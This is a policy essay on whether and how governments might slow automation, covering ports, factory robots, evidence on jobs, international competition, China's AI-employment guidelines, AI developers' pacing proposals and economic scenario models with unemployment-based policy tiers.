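Automating a port brings smaller benefits than its advocates often suggest. The consulting firm McKinsey reported in *The Future of Automated Ports* (2018) that operating costs fell by 15% to 35% at automated terminals, but productivity fell by 7% to 15%, although firms had expected it to rise. The International Transport Forum concluded in *Container Port Automation* (2021) that automated ports are generally no more productive than conventional ones. Machines handle predictable movements well, but ships arrive late and containers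 come off in an awkward order. Ports also differ in ship size, hours and land, so a simple comparison can't isolate the effect of automation. Where land is scarce or wages are high, a terminal may still gain by automating.

Studies of jobs at the two automated terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach reach opposite conclusions. Nacht and Henry (2022), commissioned by the employers' association, found that paid hours had risen by 31.5% since 2015, compared with 13.9% at the ports' other terminals. The Economic Roundtable (2022), funded by the dockworkers' union, estimated that automation had eliminated the equivalent of 572 full-time jobs a year in 2020 and 2021. Both could be right, because an automated terminal can attract enough extra cargo to increase total hours while using fewer hours per container than it would without automation. Some of the extra cargo may also have come from neighbouring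 terminals, which would then have lost work.

### Robots on the factory floor

An American employer can install a factory robot without notifying the government or getting any equivalent of a driving permit, so officials have less warning of new robots than of new driverless vehicles. Figures on installations come mainly from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, and arrive a year or so late. The federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, has no standard specifically for robots and relies on general rules about guarding machines and preventing known hazards. Most firms follow ISO 10218, an international standard that specifies when a robot needs a fence and how hard it may press against a person.

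Existing safety rules don't fit humanoid robots well. If an industrial arm is about to hit someone, a safety system stops it by cutting its power. A robot balancing on two legs may fall over when its power is cut, possibly onto the person the safety system was meant to protect. Standards bodies are drafting rules for robots that have to balance, and until those exist many employers will keep humanoids in separate areas. Keeping them apart removes much of the advantage of a machine that can stand at the same bench as a person. A clear standard could speed up adoption even if it is strict, because manufacturers would know what to build and insurers would know what to check.

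European law is becoming stricter. From January 2027, new EU rules on machinery are due to require outside assessment of some safety components that use machine learning. A revised product liability directive, covering products sold after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product, so people injured by a faulty robot will be able to claim compensation from the company that supplied its AI without proving negligence. In the United States, workers' compensation insurance pays injured employees regardless of fault and usually stops them from suing their employer, but they can still sue the robot's manufacturer. Manufacturers include the risk of such lawsuits in their prices. If humanoids injure few people, premiums and prices should fall, and adoption will speed up without any change in the law.

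China uses public support to speed up adoption. *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (MIIT, 2026), which eight government bodies published in January, sets targets for 2027 that include 1,000 industrial AI agents, 100 high-quality industrial datasets and 500 typical uses for other firms to copy. None of these targets is for robots, but the plan also calls for pilot bases and training grounds for humanoids, model production lines, and priority for using humanoids in typical factories. It encourages large state-owned companies to provide places to try the technology, and local governments to give firms vouchers for computing power and AI models.

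Public training centres for robots can ease the shortage of data on physical skills by sharing their recordings with every manufacturer, so that each firm doesn't have to pay for its own. A government-backed centre in Shanghai opened with about 100 humanoid robots in January 2025. State-owned factories can also buy early models that private firms would reject as too slow, which gives manufacturers experience and income before the machines are profitable.

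Firms may produce robots to collect government support rather than to meet customers' needs. In November 2025 China's economic planning agency warned of a possible bubble, with more than 150 companies making humanoids, many of them similar. China was already far ahead in conventional automation, installing about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half the world total, compared with about 34,000 in the United States. It is hard to know how much of that lead came from subsidies, because China also has many local suppliers and far more factories that can use robots.

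Unions can resist humanoid robots too, but manufacturers have more ways around them than port operators do. Hyundai's South Korean union warned in January 2026 that it would accept no humanoids on production lines without an agreement. The company plans to start using them in 2028 at its plant in the US state of Georgia, where that union has no members. Port operators and taxi companies can't shift work elsewhere in this way, because a harbour can't be moved and taxi passengers want to travel within their own city.

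### What industrial robots did to jobs

The best evidence on how general-purpose robots might affect jobs and wages comes from industrial robots. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) compared local areas of the United States between 1990 and 2007. Some areas specialised in industries, such as car making, that were also adopting robots quickly in Europe, so local conditions probably didn't cause the adoption. One more robot per 1,000 workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. About 3.3 people lost work for each robot, after allowing for other areas' gains from cheaper goods.

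The result was different in Germany, which had many more robots per worker. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) found in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* that each robot eliminated about two manufacturing jobs, but that new service jobs offset the loss. Most existing workers stayed with their employer, often in a different role. Young people were affected more because factories recruited fewer of them. In Japan, Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2024) found in *Robots and Employment* that falling robot prices increased the number of both robots and jobs.

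One reason for these disagreements is that robots affect firms and industries differently. *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) found that French manufacturers that bought robots hired more people, but their competitors cut jobs and employment in the industry as a whole fell. A study of only the firms that buy robots will therefore miss the losses elsewhere. National conditions also matter. Japanese and German manufacturers export heavily, so robots could help them win foreign customers and create work at home. German works councils also give employers a reason to retrain staff instead of dismissing them.

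These results carry over only partly to humanoids. The American estimate comes from a period when the country added about one robot per 1,000 workers over 14 years. If firms installed ten million general-purpose robots, they would add more than 60 per 1,000 workers, and scaling up the estimate would imply a fall of about 12 percentage points in the share of people in work. That isn't a forecast, because nobody has observed a change close to that size. Robots would also become cheaper and lower the price of many goods and services, which could create more jobs than the earlier wave did.

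Industrial robots were also confined to a few industries. When they displaced welders in Germany, younger workers could find jobs in hospitals, shops or warehouses because no robot could do that work. General-purpose robots would be able to do some of those service jobs too. Slowing their adoption through permits or safety rules would then help less, because displaced workers would have fewer jobs to move into.

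## Can one country set its own pace?

Hyundai can put humanoids to work in the US state of Georgia while its South Korean union resists them at home. Firms' ability to move work abroad underlies the most common objection to slowing automation in a single country. A country that slows down, the argument goes, produces less because its firms use worse methods. Foreign rivals that automate take those firms' customers, and some firms move abroad. Eventually the country loses influence, because the nations that build and use the technology set the standards for it and can afford stronger armies. The delay doesn't help the country's workers either, because they lose their jobs to automated foreign competitors.

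Slower automation would reduce output even in a country with no rivals. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a RAND study (Sytsma, 2025), compares a future in which AI assists people with one in which it works autonomously. Giving up autonomous AI until 2045 would be worthwhile only if it brought other benefits, such as safety or a fairer distribution of income, worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP. Spread evenly over 20 years, that is 6% to 14% of today's output each year. But few governments propose giving it up altogether. Levy Yeyati's slow path only postpones the gains, and costs 6% to 42% of a single year's output.

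The claim about influence treats building the best AI and using it widely as the same thing. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, ran a task force with the chipmaker NVIDIA on preparing American workers for AI. SCSP's *Preliminary Findings Task Force Report* (2026) argues that American leadership requires a workforce ready to use the technology as well as invent it. NVIDIA has an interest in this conclusion because it sells more chips if more people use AI, but the argument has some merit, since sales to ordinary firms help pay for the next generation of models. Those sales come from all over the world, though, so a rule that kept nurses or lorry drivers in their jobs in one country would reduce them only slightly.

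### Office services, factory goods and local work

Foreign competition matters most in services that a supplier can deliver online. Suppose a country puts a 15% tax on software that replaces claims clerks. Software that cost an insurer $48,000 a year now costs $55,200, so the insurer keeps a clerk who costs $53,800. But if the tax covers only software that the insurer runs itself, a contractor abroad can process the claims with the same software for $48,000. The clerk then loses the job and the government collects no tax.

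A government can close this gap by taxing the service wherever the contractor performs it. Rules about decisions also work well when the software runs abroad. For example, only a licensed clinician can refuse treatment as medically unnecessary for a Californian insurer, wherever its software runs.

Neither approach helps a country that exports office work. More than a million people in the Philippines work in call centres and back offices for foreign clients. If the government slowed automation there, the clients could move to another country or buy the software themselves, so the competition argument is close to right for this kind of work.

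Manufactured goods are less exposed, because shipping and tariffs give domestic factories some protection. Suppose a car part costs $100, including $20 of labour, and robots halve the labour cost. A foreign factory with robots can sell the part for $90. A domestic factory without them loses the order if shipping and tariffs add $5, but keeps it if they add $12. In France, manufacturers that bought robots grew while their competitors cut jobs, and something similar probably happens across borders.

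A country that falls behind in every industry would still export something. Its currency or wages would fall until some of its goods became competitive again, and it could buy cheaper goods from the countries that had automated. The loss would therefore mainly be lower living standards than it could have had, though these adjustments would do little to help a town whose only factory had closed.

Care and passenger transport face almost no foreign competition. Nursing homes in Ohio don't compete with those in Osaka, nor do New York's taxis compete with driverless ones in Shanghai. Residents, passengers and taxpayers still bear the cost of slower automation in these sectors. Domestic makers of care robots or driverless cars also lose a home market in which to learn, although their country could buy foreign machines later, probably for less.

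Freight falls in between, because factories pay for it. If trucking makes up 4% of a manufacturer's costs, and removing the driver saves the driver's full $1 share of the $2.26 cost per mile, the manufacturer's costs fall by less than 2%. That might decide who wins an order in a business with thin margins, but it is unlikely to make an industry relocate. A warehouse that promises next-day delivery also has to stay near its customers, though one close to a border could move across it.

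Governments therefore have the most freedom to set their own pace in local physical work, which they can also control most firmly through permits, licences and the prices they pay for care. They have the least freedom in exported office services, which are also the easiest to automate soon.

### RAND's case for improving what is already automated

In *Managing AI's Economic Future*, Sytsma looks for policies that would work reasonably well whatever AI turns out to do. Sytsma distinguishes horizontal automation, in which machines take over work that people do, from vertical automation, which improves processes that machines already run. A warehouse automates horizontally when robots take over packing boxes from its workers, and vertically when it speeds up the robots that already carry its shelves.

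Sytsma simulated 81 policy packages, each a different mix of incentives and disincentives for the two kinds, across thousands of possible futures. The futures varied in how fast automation spreads, how much it raises productivity, and how far the tasks in production depend on one another. Sytsma then scored each package on income growth, inequality growth, regret and robustness. Regret is the gap between what a package achieves in a given future and what the best package achieves there. If a package yields 2% growth and the best yields 3%, its regret is one percentage point. Robustness is the share of futures in which a package reaches a given goal.

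Every top-performing package included strong incentives for vertical automation, whatever the goal. Whether a government should also encourage horizontal automation or hold it back depended mainly on how hard it is to automate new tasks and how quickly automation spreads without help. Many packages could deliver moderate growth, but far fewer could deliver growth fast enough to change which country leads the world economy. Those needed specific technological conditions, even if the government accepted more inequality.

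Sytsma recommends strongly encouraging vertical automation and moderately restraining horizontal automation, particularly for a government that wants to keep growth at its historical rate and limit inequality. Taxes, professional standards and labour organisations could do this without new restrictions. Encouraging vertical automation makes economic sense because a better machine for a task that people no longer do lowers costs without displacing anyone directly, and cheaper output can raise demand for the work that people still do.

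The distinction is much easier to apply to robots than to office software. Suppose an insurer's system handles 90 of every 100 claims and an upgrade lets it handle 95. The supplier has improved an automated process, but the clerks who used to handle those five extra claims have lost that work. Most upgrades to a general-purpose AI model probably both improve existing automation and take over work from people. Sytsma accepts that researchers still need ways to tell the two effects apart in firms and industries, and governments would need them too to design a subsidy. The study also measures income and inequality, which are little help in estimating how many customers a cautious country would lose to its rivals.

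### China's two sets of instructions

American opponents of a slowdown usually have China in mind as the rival, but China's own government has started asking officials to watch the pace. On October 23, 2026, the General Office of the State Council, China's cabinet, published guidelines on AI and employment. They set out 18 tasks in six areas, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026). The full text appears in Yicai's *国办：拓展新兴领域人工智能就业新空间* (2026).

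| Area | Examples of tasks |
|---|---|
| Job creation | Open a loan scheme for firms that keep or add staff to qualifying AI companies; set standards for new occupations such as AI trainer |
| Adoption | Use AI first where workers are scarce or the work is dangerous; assess the risk that projects pose to jobs |
| Skills | Add short AI courses at universities; train graduates, migrant workers and unemployed people |
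| Employment services | Help displaced workers find new jobs; pay unemployment insurance on time and in full |
| Workers' protections | Extend a trial of injury cover for platform workers; act against discrimination by hiring software |
| Monitoring | Share data between departments; add AI to existing plans for preventing mass unemployment |

China's guidelines come closest to slowing automation in their passage on adoption. It tells officials to be careful about the "scope, pace, and intensity" of AI in labour-intensive industries, to minimise the impact on workers (translation from Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs*, 2026). The passage also encourages firms to try an "unemployment buffer period", in which they would warn affected workers before a large roll-out and help them change jobs.

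Very little of this binds firms. The document is an "opinion" addressed to provincial governments and ministries, which are to carry it out according to local conditions. It contains no penalties, deadlines or numerical limits, and firms are encouraged but not required to give notice. The firmest wording concerns AI projects in the field of market access, meaning the rules on who may enter an industry. If such a project could eliminate many jobs, reviewers have to assess the employment risk. They don't have to reject the project if the risk is high, but departments are supposed to arrange help for the workers. China's officials can put pressure on companies, especially state-owned ones, without a written rule, so the guidelines may matter more than their wording suggests, but nobody can yet measure by how much.

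The same government wants AI used nearly everywhere. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It set a target for new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. These figures don't measure how much work AI takes over, since the devices include phones and home appliances. The plan already favoured AI for dangerous and short-staffed jobs and called for assessments of employment risk, so the new guidelines mainly add the caution about labour-intensive industries, the buffer period and the review of individual projects.

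Chinese officials now have a numerical target for AI adoption but none for the jobs they should protect. A provincial governor whose superiors check both will probably find it easier to show progress on adoption. The "AI + Manufacturing" plan from MIIT and other bodies also encourages adoption, including through support for humanoid robots in factories. According to Xinhua, more than 30% of manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan (about $3 million) used AI by the end of 2025.

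China has domestic reasons to be cautious about automation. In *China unveils 'employment-first' plan that includes developing new AI-related jobs*, published in the South China Morning Post, Huang describes growing pressure on the job prospects of graduates and migrant workers. The plan covers 2026 to 2030 and also aims to stabilise employment in labour-intensive industries. Yicai Global quotes Wei Qijia, a researcher at a state planning institute, who suggests regulating displacement that brings no benefit to society. Chinese competition is a weaker reason for other countries to reject every limit on automation, because China is considering limits too. It remains a strong reason in export industries, since China's caution could disappear without any change in the law.

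### Where workers are scarce

Japan and South Korea have less reason to slow automation. Japan's population aged 15 to 64 has shrunk by about 15% since its peak in 1995. In a Carnegie Endowment article, *From Labor Scarcity to AI Society*, Draudt-Véjares and Zhuang (2026) find that governments in both countries, and in China, Taiwan and Singapore, see AI as a way to make better use of scarce workers. Firms there struggle to recruit because workforces are shrinking, people's skills don't match the vacancies, and law and politics limit immigration. Japan's subsidies for care robots, for example, went to nursing homes that couldn't fill their posts.

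The shortage varies by type of work. Draudt-Véjares and Zhuang point out that demand for workers has stayed strong in services, trades, manufacturing and farming while universities have produced more graduates. The case for automation is therefore strongest in physical work, but AI is better at the office work that graduates want. In China, about 70% of unemployed young people have degrees, according to Nie Riming of the Shanghai Institute of Finance and Law, whom Huang quotes. An ageing country could therefore have too few carers and too many junior analysts, and automating office work would add to the surplus of analysts. Hyundai's dispute with its union shows that a national labour shortage does not reassure workers whose jobs are at risk.

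Western governments mostly leave the overall pace to firms. The EU's AI Act treats software used to hire, evaluate or dismiss workers as high-risk, so it regulates how firms use AI to manage staff but doesn't stop them from replacing staff with it. The UK government's AI Opportunities Action Plan of 2025 aims to speed up adoption. In the United States, the federal government presents AI as a race with China, while some states reserve particular tasks for people. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a federal moratorium on new AI data centres. It would limit American computing capacity, but American firms could still buy AI services run in other countries.

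### What parliaments say about AI and work

Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, examined how politicians in 33 national parliaments discuss these choices. They used a multilingual search and a language model, whose coding they validated, to pick out speeches about AI and work from 1,514,950 speeches between 2023 and 2026. They recorded whether each speaker described AI as a threat or an opportunity for work, and which responses the speaker proposed. They then compared party families, allowing for differences between countries, individual parties and years.

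| Response | Share of mentions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | 55.2% | Support for firms, infrastructure, public AI strategies |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% | Safeguards, worker voice, limits on surveillance, moratoria, robot taxes |
| Training | 20.6% | Reskilling, lifelong learning |
| Compensation | 2.3% | Unemployment insurance, basic income, shorter working hours |

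Chueri and Törnberg contrast the tiny share for compensation with earlier research on automation, which assumed that politics begins once workers have lost out and is then about how to compensate them. Conservative, liberal and Christian-democratic parties mostly described AI as an opportunity. So did the radical right, although workers exposed to automation are more likely to vote for it. Social democrats saw AI about equally as a threat and an opportunity but still leaned towards promoting its adoption. Greens leaned towards seeing it as a threat and split evenly between promoting and regulating it. Only the radical left mainly wanted to restrict it. All party families mentioned training at similar rates.

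Parties in government were more favourable to AI than parties in opposition, even after allowing for party family, country and year. Governments may worry more about investment and competitiveness because voters hold them responsible for the economy. But opposition parties also criticise whatever a government is doing, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

Support for slower automation is probably smaller than 21.8%, because that category covers everything from a ban on spying on staff to a robot tax, and a politician could want the first while opposing the second. Speeches about AI and work made up less than 1% of all speeches even in 2026, so most parties have yet to commit firmly. Parliaments may still be debating benefits despite the low figure for compensation, because a debate about unemployment insurance counts only if it mentions AI.

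### Could firms or countries slow down together?

The competition argument also applies to AI developers. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) applies a similar argument to Anthropic. He argues that a developer that slowed down alone would lose commercial ground to its rivals, and that democratic countries that stopped building AI would leave it to authoritarian ones. Companies that slowed down together could gain time for safety work without losing their market position.

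The essay sets out three steps. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's, which Anthropic has committed to do. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. Third, the governments of those countries would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, so some of the coordination between companies is legally difficult without government support, as Amodei acknowledges. A voluntary agreement would also be as fragile as one between firms in the layoff trap.

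In November 2026 Anthropic went further alone, delaying pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. It also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls Amodei's latest essay a step in the right direction that doesn't go far enough. The group would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. It would resume, slowly, only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable.

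Even a legally required wait would probably not gain the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risks. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are this short because researchers could keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. They are longer than the waits themselves, presumably because the wait recurs with each new model.

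In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, published on the technology policy site Tech Policy Press, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry set its own pace. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it, and that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX welcomed the idea. A common speed limit would tend to preserve the leaders' advantage over newcomers, so a government that imposed one would need to set it independently of the industry.

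Forecasters disagree with Amodei about how much one country can achieve. Lifland argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the US lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. But American limits might also slow China. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reason in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese companies would have less to steal and weaker American models to copy through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. This effect would shrink as Chinese developers made more advances of their own.

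All these proposals concern how fast AI improves, mainly for reasons of safety. They would have a weaker effect on jobs, at least at first. If every developer stopped training tomorrow, insurers would still spend years connecting existing models to their claims systems, and robot makers would keep expanding their factories. A government that wants to protect insurance clerks would have to influence how firms adopt AI. International agreements on adoption are harder to enforce than agreements on training, because millions of firms decide whether to replace a clerk. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, and they do so in very large data centres that inspectors could in principle monitor.

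The global minimum corporate tax is a partial precedent for a common automation tax. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum rate of 15%, so that companies would gain less by moving profits to low-tax countries. In January 2026 they agreed to exempt multinationals based in the United States from the main rules. A large economy might also demand an exemption from an automation tax, and countries would have to agree on a definition of automation. A country could avoid both problems for services sold to domestic customers by taxing imports at the same rate as home suppliers. That would not protect its exports, so a country like the Philippines could slow automation safely only if its competitors did too.

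## How can governments decide before they know how far AI will go?

To choose a pace, governments also have to guess how capable AI and robots will become, and forecasts differ by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews predictions for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Both prediction markets and models based on growth in computing power put its arrival in the 2030s. AI researchers were more cautious in the latest large survey, with median dates of 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for machines that can do every occupation.

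The 69-year gap between the forecasts for automating every task and every occupation is odd, because an occupation is a collection of tasks. The review attributes the gap to the time that deployment takes, but both survey questions were about what would be feasible, so their wording probably explains much of it. The forecasts also date from 2023, when the researchers' median date for automating every task was 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before.

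In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an even chance that AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, said 2028, and the public said 2037.

Past forecasts have both underestimated and overestimated the pace of AI. In a tournament that the institute ran in 2022, superforecasters gave AI about a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it about 9%. AI reached it in July 2025. In contrast, Elon Musk predicted in 2019 that more than a million robotaxis would be on the road within about a year, but seven years later American robotaxis numbered in the thousands. These are only two examples, but they fit the evidence that software spreads faster than machines.

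Economists disagree with AI developers about which jobs will be lost. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 skilled forecasters and 401 members of the public, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. According to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*, the economists ranked clerical workers, assemblers and machine operators near the bottom for job growth to 2030, and thought manual jobs were more likely to shrink than office jobs. They may be assuming that the long decline of factory work, which began well before AI, will continue.

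### Three courses for the next decade

The most likely course is that AI takes over much office work within a few years and robots take over much physical work years later. The economist Anton Korinek gives the same order in slides published by the Bank of England, but has robots arriving "soon" after. A government that expected this sequence would add training places now for nurses, electricians and other in-person workers, because displaced office workers would need those jobs. It would also set safety standards for robots and start counting them before they become common. The danger is treating physical work as permanently safe from automation. If driverless trucks became common in five years, a claims clerk who spent the next year retraining as a truck driver would get only four years of work from it.

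AI could also automate software work and physical labour at the same time, for example by greatly speeding up the design of robots. Retraining would then help much less, because the jobs people trained for would be disappearing too. A government preparing for this would look for ways to provide income that don't depend on having a job, and for taxes that don't depend on wages. Permits for driverless vehicles and robots would become more useful for slowing automation, since physical work could otherwise not take in displaced workers.

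In the third course both move slowly, because firms struggle to use what developers build. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, cites figures from the payments company Ramp showing that the share of American businesses paying for AI rose by only 0.4 percentage points in August, to 56.1%. In this course, ordinary help for particular towns and occupations would be enough, and a heavy tax on automation would mostly delay already modest gains.

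### A model of the years to 2030

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), published by Anthropic's research institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues turn assumptions like these into figures for the US economy. They divide workers into those whose work AI can affect (office, professional, managerial and sales workers, 62% of the total) and those whose work it can't. They don't assign probabilities to the scenarios.

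| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Share of all tasks that AI can affect (14% in mid-2026) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people or firms use AI for those tasks (10% in mid-2026) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of that use in which AI works without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
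| **Results in 2030** | | | |
| Output, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Office workers' pay, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other workers' pay, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share (60% at the start) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, office workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

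In the substantial scenario, AI performs 30% × 40%, or 12%, of the work that people did before. Three-quarters of that, or 9%, needs no person. New tasks replace a quarter of the loss, so people lose about 7% of their work overall. The same calculation gives a loss of 1% in the modest scenario and 27% in the extreme one.

Korinek and colleagues assume that displaced office workers search badly for jobs outside their own field. In normal times, about one in seven people who find a job moves between the two groups, which implies that searching in the other group is about 17% as effective as searching in one's own. That effectiveness falls to 8% in the substantial scenario and 4% in the extreme one. Office pay also adjusts slowly, closing half the gap to its new level each year, so firms lay off people they might have kept at lower pay.

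In the extreme scenario, a transfer of about 9% of output would restore office workers' income and still leave everyone else more than 20% better off. But this depends on AI being very productive. If AI displaces people as aggressively as in the extreme scenario, while its reach and productivity match the substantial scenario and new equipment is hard to finance, restoring office workers' income would take 84% of the gains.

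Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults for their own assumptions. When they put the median answers into the model, the results were close to the substantial scenario, with unemployment of 4.6%. Answers varied widely, with about 30% expecting AI to save no time on tasks that suit it and 49% expecting it to cut the time at least in half.

The model's biggest gap is that it omits the fall in consumer spending that drives the layoff trap, so it probably understates unemployment in the extreme scenario unless a central bank makes up the lost spending. It also leaves out recessions, financial crises, advances in robots and any government response. The model assumes that displaced workers who move to the other group immediately earn that group's full wage, although people who change occupation usually take a pay cut.

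Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lists further objections from economists who reviewed the work. Some doubted that exposed occupations will shrink at all, and some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment. Others thought the model underestimates how much AI could speed up research. According to Nolan, the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas dismiss double-digit growth within a decade. Moll argues that it would require, among other things, faster adoption than for any earlier technology and enough demand to absorb the extra output.

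The model's three scenarios start from the same measurements in 2026, and almost all the difference between them appears after 2027. Even good data over the next year may therefore not show governments which scenario is under way.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Governments can prepare measures in advance and have them take effect when a measurable condition is met. Anthropic (2026) proposed this for the United States in June, with unemployment as the main trigger.

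| Tier | Unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 5%, with people changing jobs often | Investment accounts for all adults; wage insurance; easier entry to licensed jobs; tax credits for firms that move staff into new roles; training grants; better job matching |
| 2 | About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits that start automatically; help for the worst-hit industries; monthly payments to people whose benefits have run out |
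| 3 | Above historical peaks | Benefits that lengthen as conditions worsen and converge on a flat rate; new taxes; more public spending on care, teaching and similar work; possibly a basic income or public wealth fund |

At Tier 2 levels, Anthropic would also support rules and incentives for firms that "manage the pace of displacement". It insists that they apply to every firm, so that none has to slow down alone. This is notable for a company that sells automation, but Anthropic doesn't say what the rules would be. They would also come late. By the time unemployment rose from June's 4.2% to 10%, about ten million more Americans would be out of work, and slowing further layoffs wouldn't help them.

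The Tier 3 threshold is vague too. Unemployment reached 10.8% in 1982, 14.8% in April 2020 and about 25% in 1933. The 11.9% in the extreme scenario is higher than only the 1982 peak.

Anthropic names a universal basic income and AI wealth funds as candidates for Tier 3 but does not yet endorse them. A basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. Paying $1,000 a month to about 270 million American adults would cost $3.2 trillion a year, or 9.5% of 2030 output in the modest scenario and 7.3% in the extreme one. The payment is therefore easier to afford in the scenario where people need it most. In the modest scenario, it would require very large taxes to solve a small problem, which is a good reason to keep it for the last tier.

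A public wealth fund fits less well in the last tier because it has to grow before it can pay people much. At a 6.5% return, paying each adult even $1,000 a year would take a fund of about $4.2 trillion, roughly twice the size of Norway's, the world's largest. A government that began buying only after unemployment reached record levels would also pay prices that already reflected the companies' success. Anthropic puts its investment accounts in Tier 1 for this reason, and admits that they won't cushion job losses that happen soon. At the same return, $1,000 deposited today would be worth less than $1,900 in ten years.

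The tiers can also conflict. Wage insurance and credits for keeping staff make sense if displaced workers will eventually find other jobs. If most won't, these measures tie income more closely to employment just as fewer people can rely on a job for income, and Anthropic expects some of the measures to be phased out.

### Would the trigger work?

Unemployment reacts late to a downturn. After the 2008 financial crisis, it peaked at 10% in October 2009, four months after the recession officially ended. AI's effects might show up even less clearly in the unemployment rate if they begin with hiring.

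The unemployment rate also leaves out people who stop looking for work. Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports that the median economist expects unemployment of 5% to 6% in 2030 however fast AI advances, because many of those affected would retire early or give up looking. In 2025, 62.6% of American adults were working or looking for work. If that figure fell to 59% while unemployment rose from 4.2% to 5.5%, the share of adults with a job would fall from 60% to less than 56%. The country would have lost about 11 million jobs and would still be in Tier 1.

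Unemployment could also understate the damage if pay falls. When Korinek and colleagues rerun the extreme scenario with office pay that adjusts instantly, unemployment is only 3.1%, but office workers earn 42% less than they would have without AI. With very rigid pay, unemployment reaches 15.2%. The same technology could therefore leave the country in Tier 1 or take it past Tier 2, depending on how employers set wages.

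The rate also cannot show whether AI is the cause. The trigger would have fired in 2009 because of a banking crisis. That matters little for income support, which people need however they lost their jobs. But rules that slow automation would have done nothing to fix the banking crisis and might have delayed the recovery.

Anthropic accepts that governments should also watch wages, underemployment, labour force participation and labour's share of income. Each would show something that the unemployment rate misses.

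| Indicator | What it could catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people aged 25 to 54 with a job | People who give up looking | Moves late, and doesn't show the cause |
| Hiring of young people in exposed jobs | Firms that stop recruiting | Also responds to interest rates |
| Office pay compared with other pay | Pressure on people who keep their jobs | Can rise if firms cut low-paid beginners |
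| Time that displaced workers take to find a job | A queue for new work | Requires following individuals |
| Labour share | Income moving to owners | Statisticians often revise it |

Relative pay looks like the most promising indicator in the model. Office pay falls behind other pay in both the substantial and extreme scenarios, at every speed of adjustment that Korinek and colleagues try. Using several indicators would raise the number of false alarms, so it makes sense to set a low threshold for benefits and a higher one for brakes on automation, including some evidence that automation is responsible.

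Congress is already considering a trigger for longer unemployment benefits. Senator Ron Wyden's Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act would let people collect benefits for 52 weeks, up from a maximum of 26 now, once unemployment reached 8.5% (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). In the model, unemployment reaches that level only in the extreme scenario. The bill would also pay up to 26 additional weeks of support to people who retrain after losing their jobs to technology. This support wouldn't depend on the national unemployment rate, but someone would have to determine why each worker lost their job.

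### What governments can and cannot measure

Surveys can show how widely firms use AI. The US Census Bureau found in late 2025 that 18% of firms used it, and that these firms employed 32% of workers. But a firm counts as a user whether it uses AI to rewrite one leaflet or to automate a department. Korinek and colleagues therefore assume that people used AI for only 10% of the task instances it could handle.

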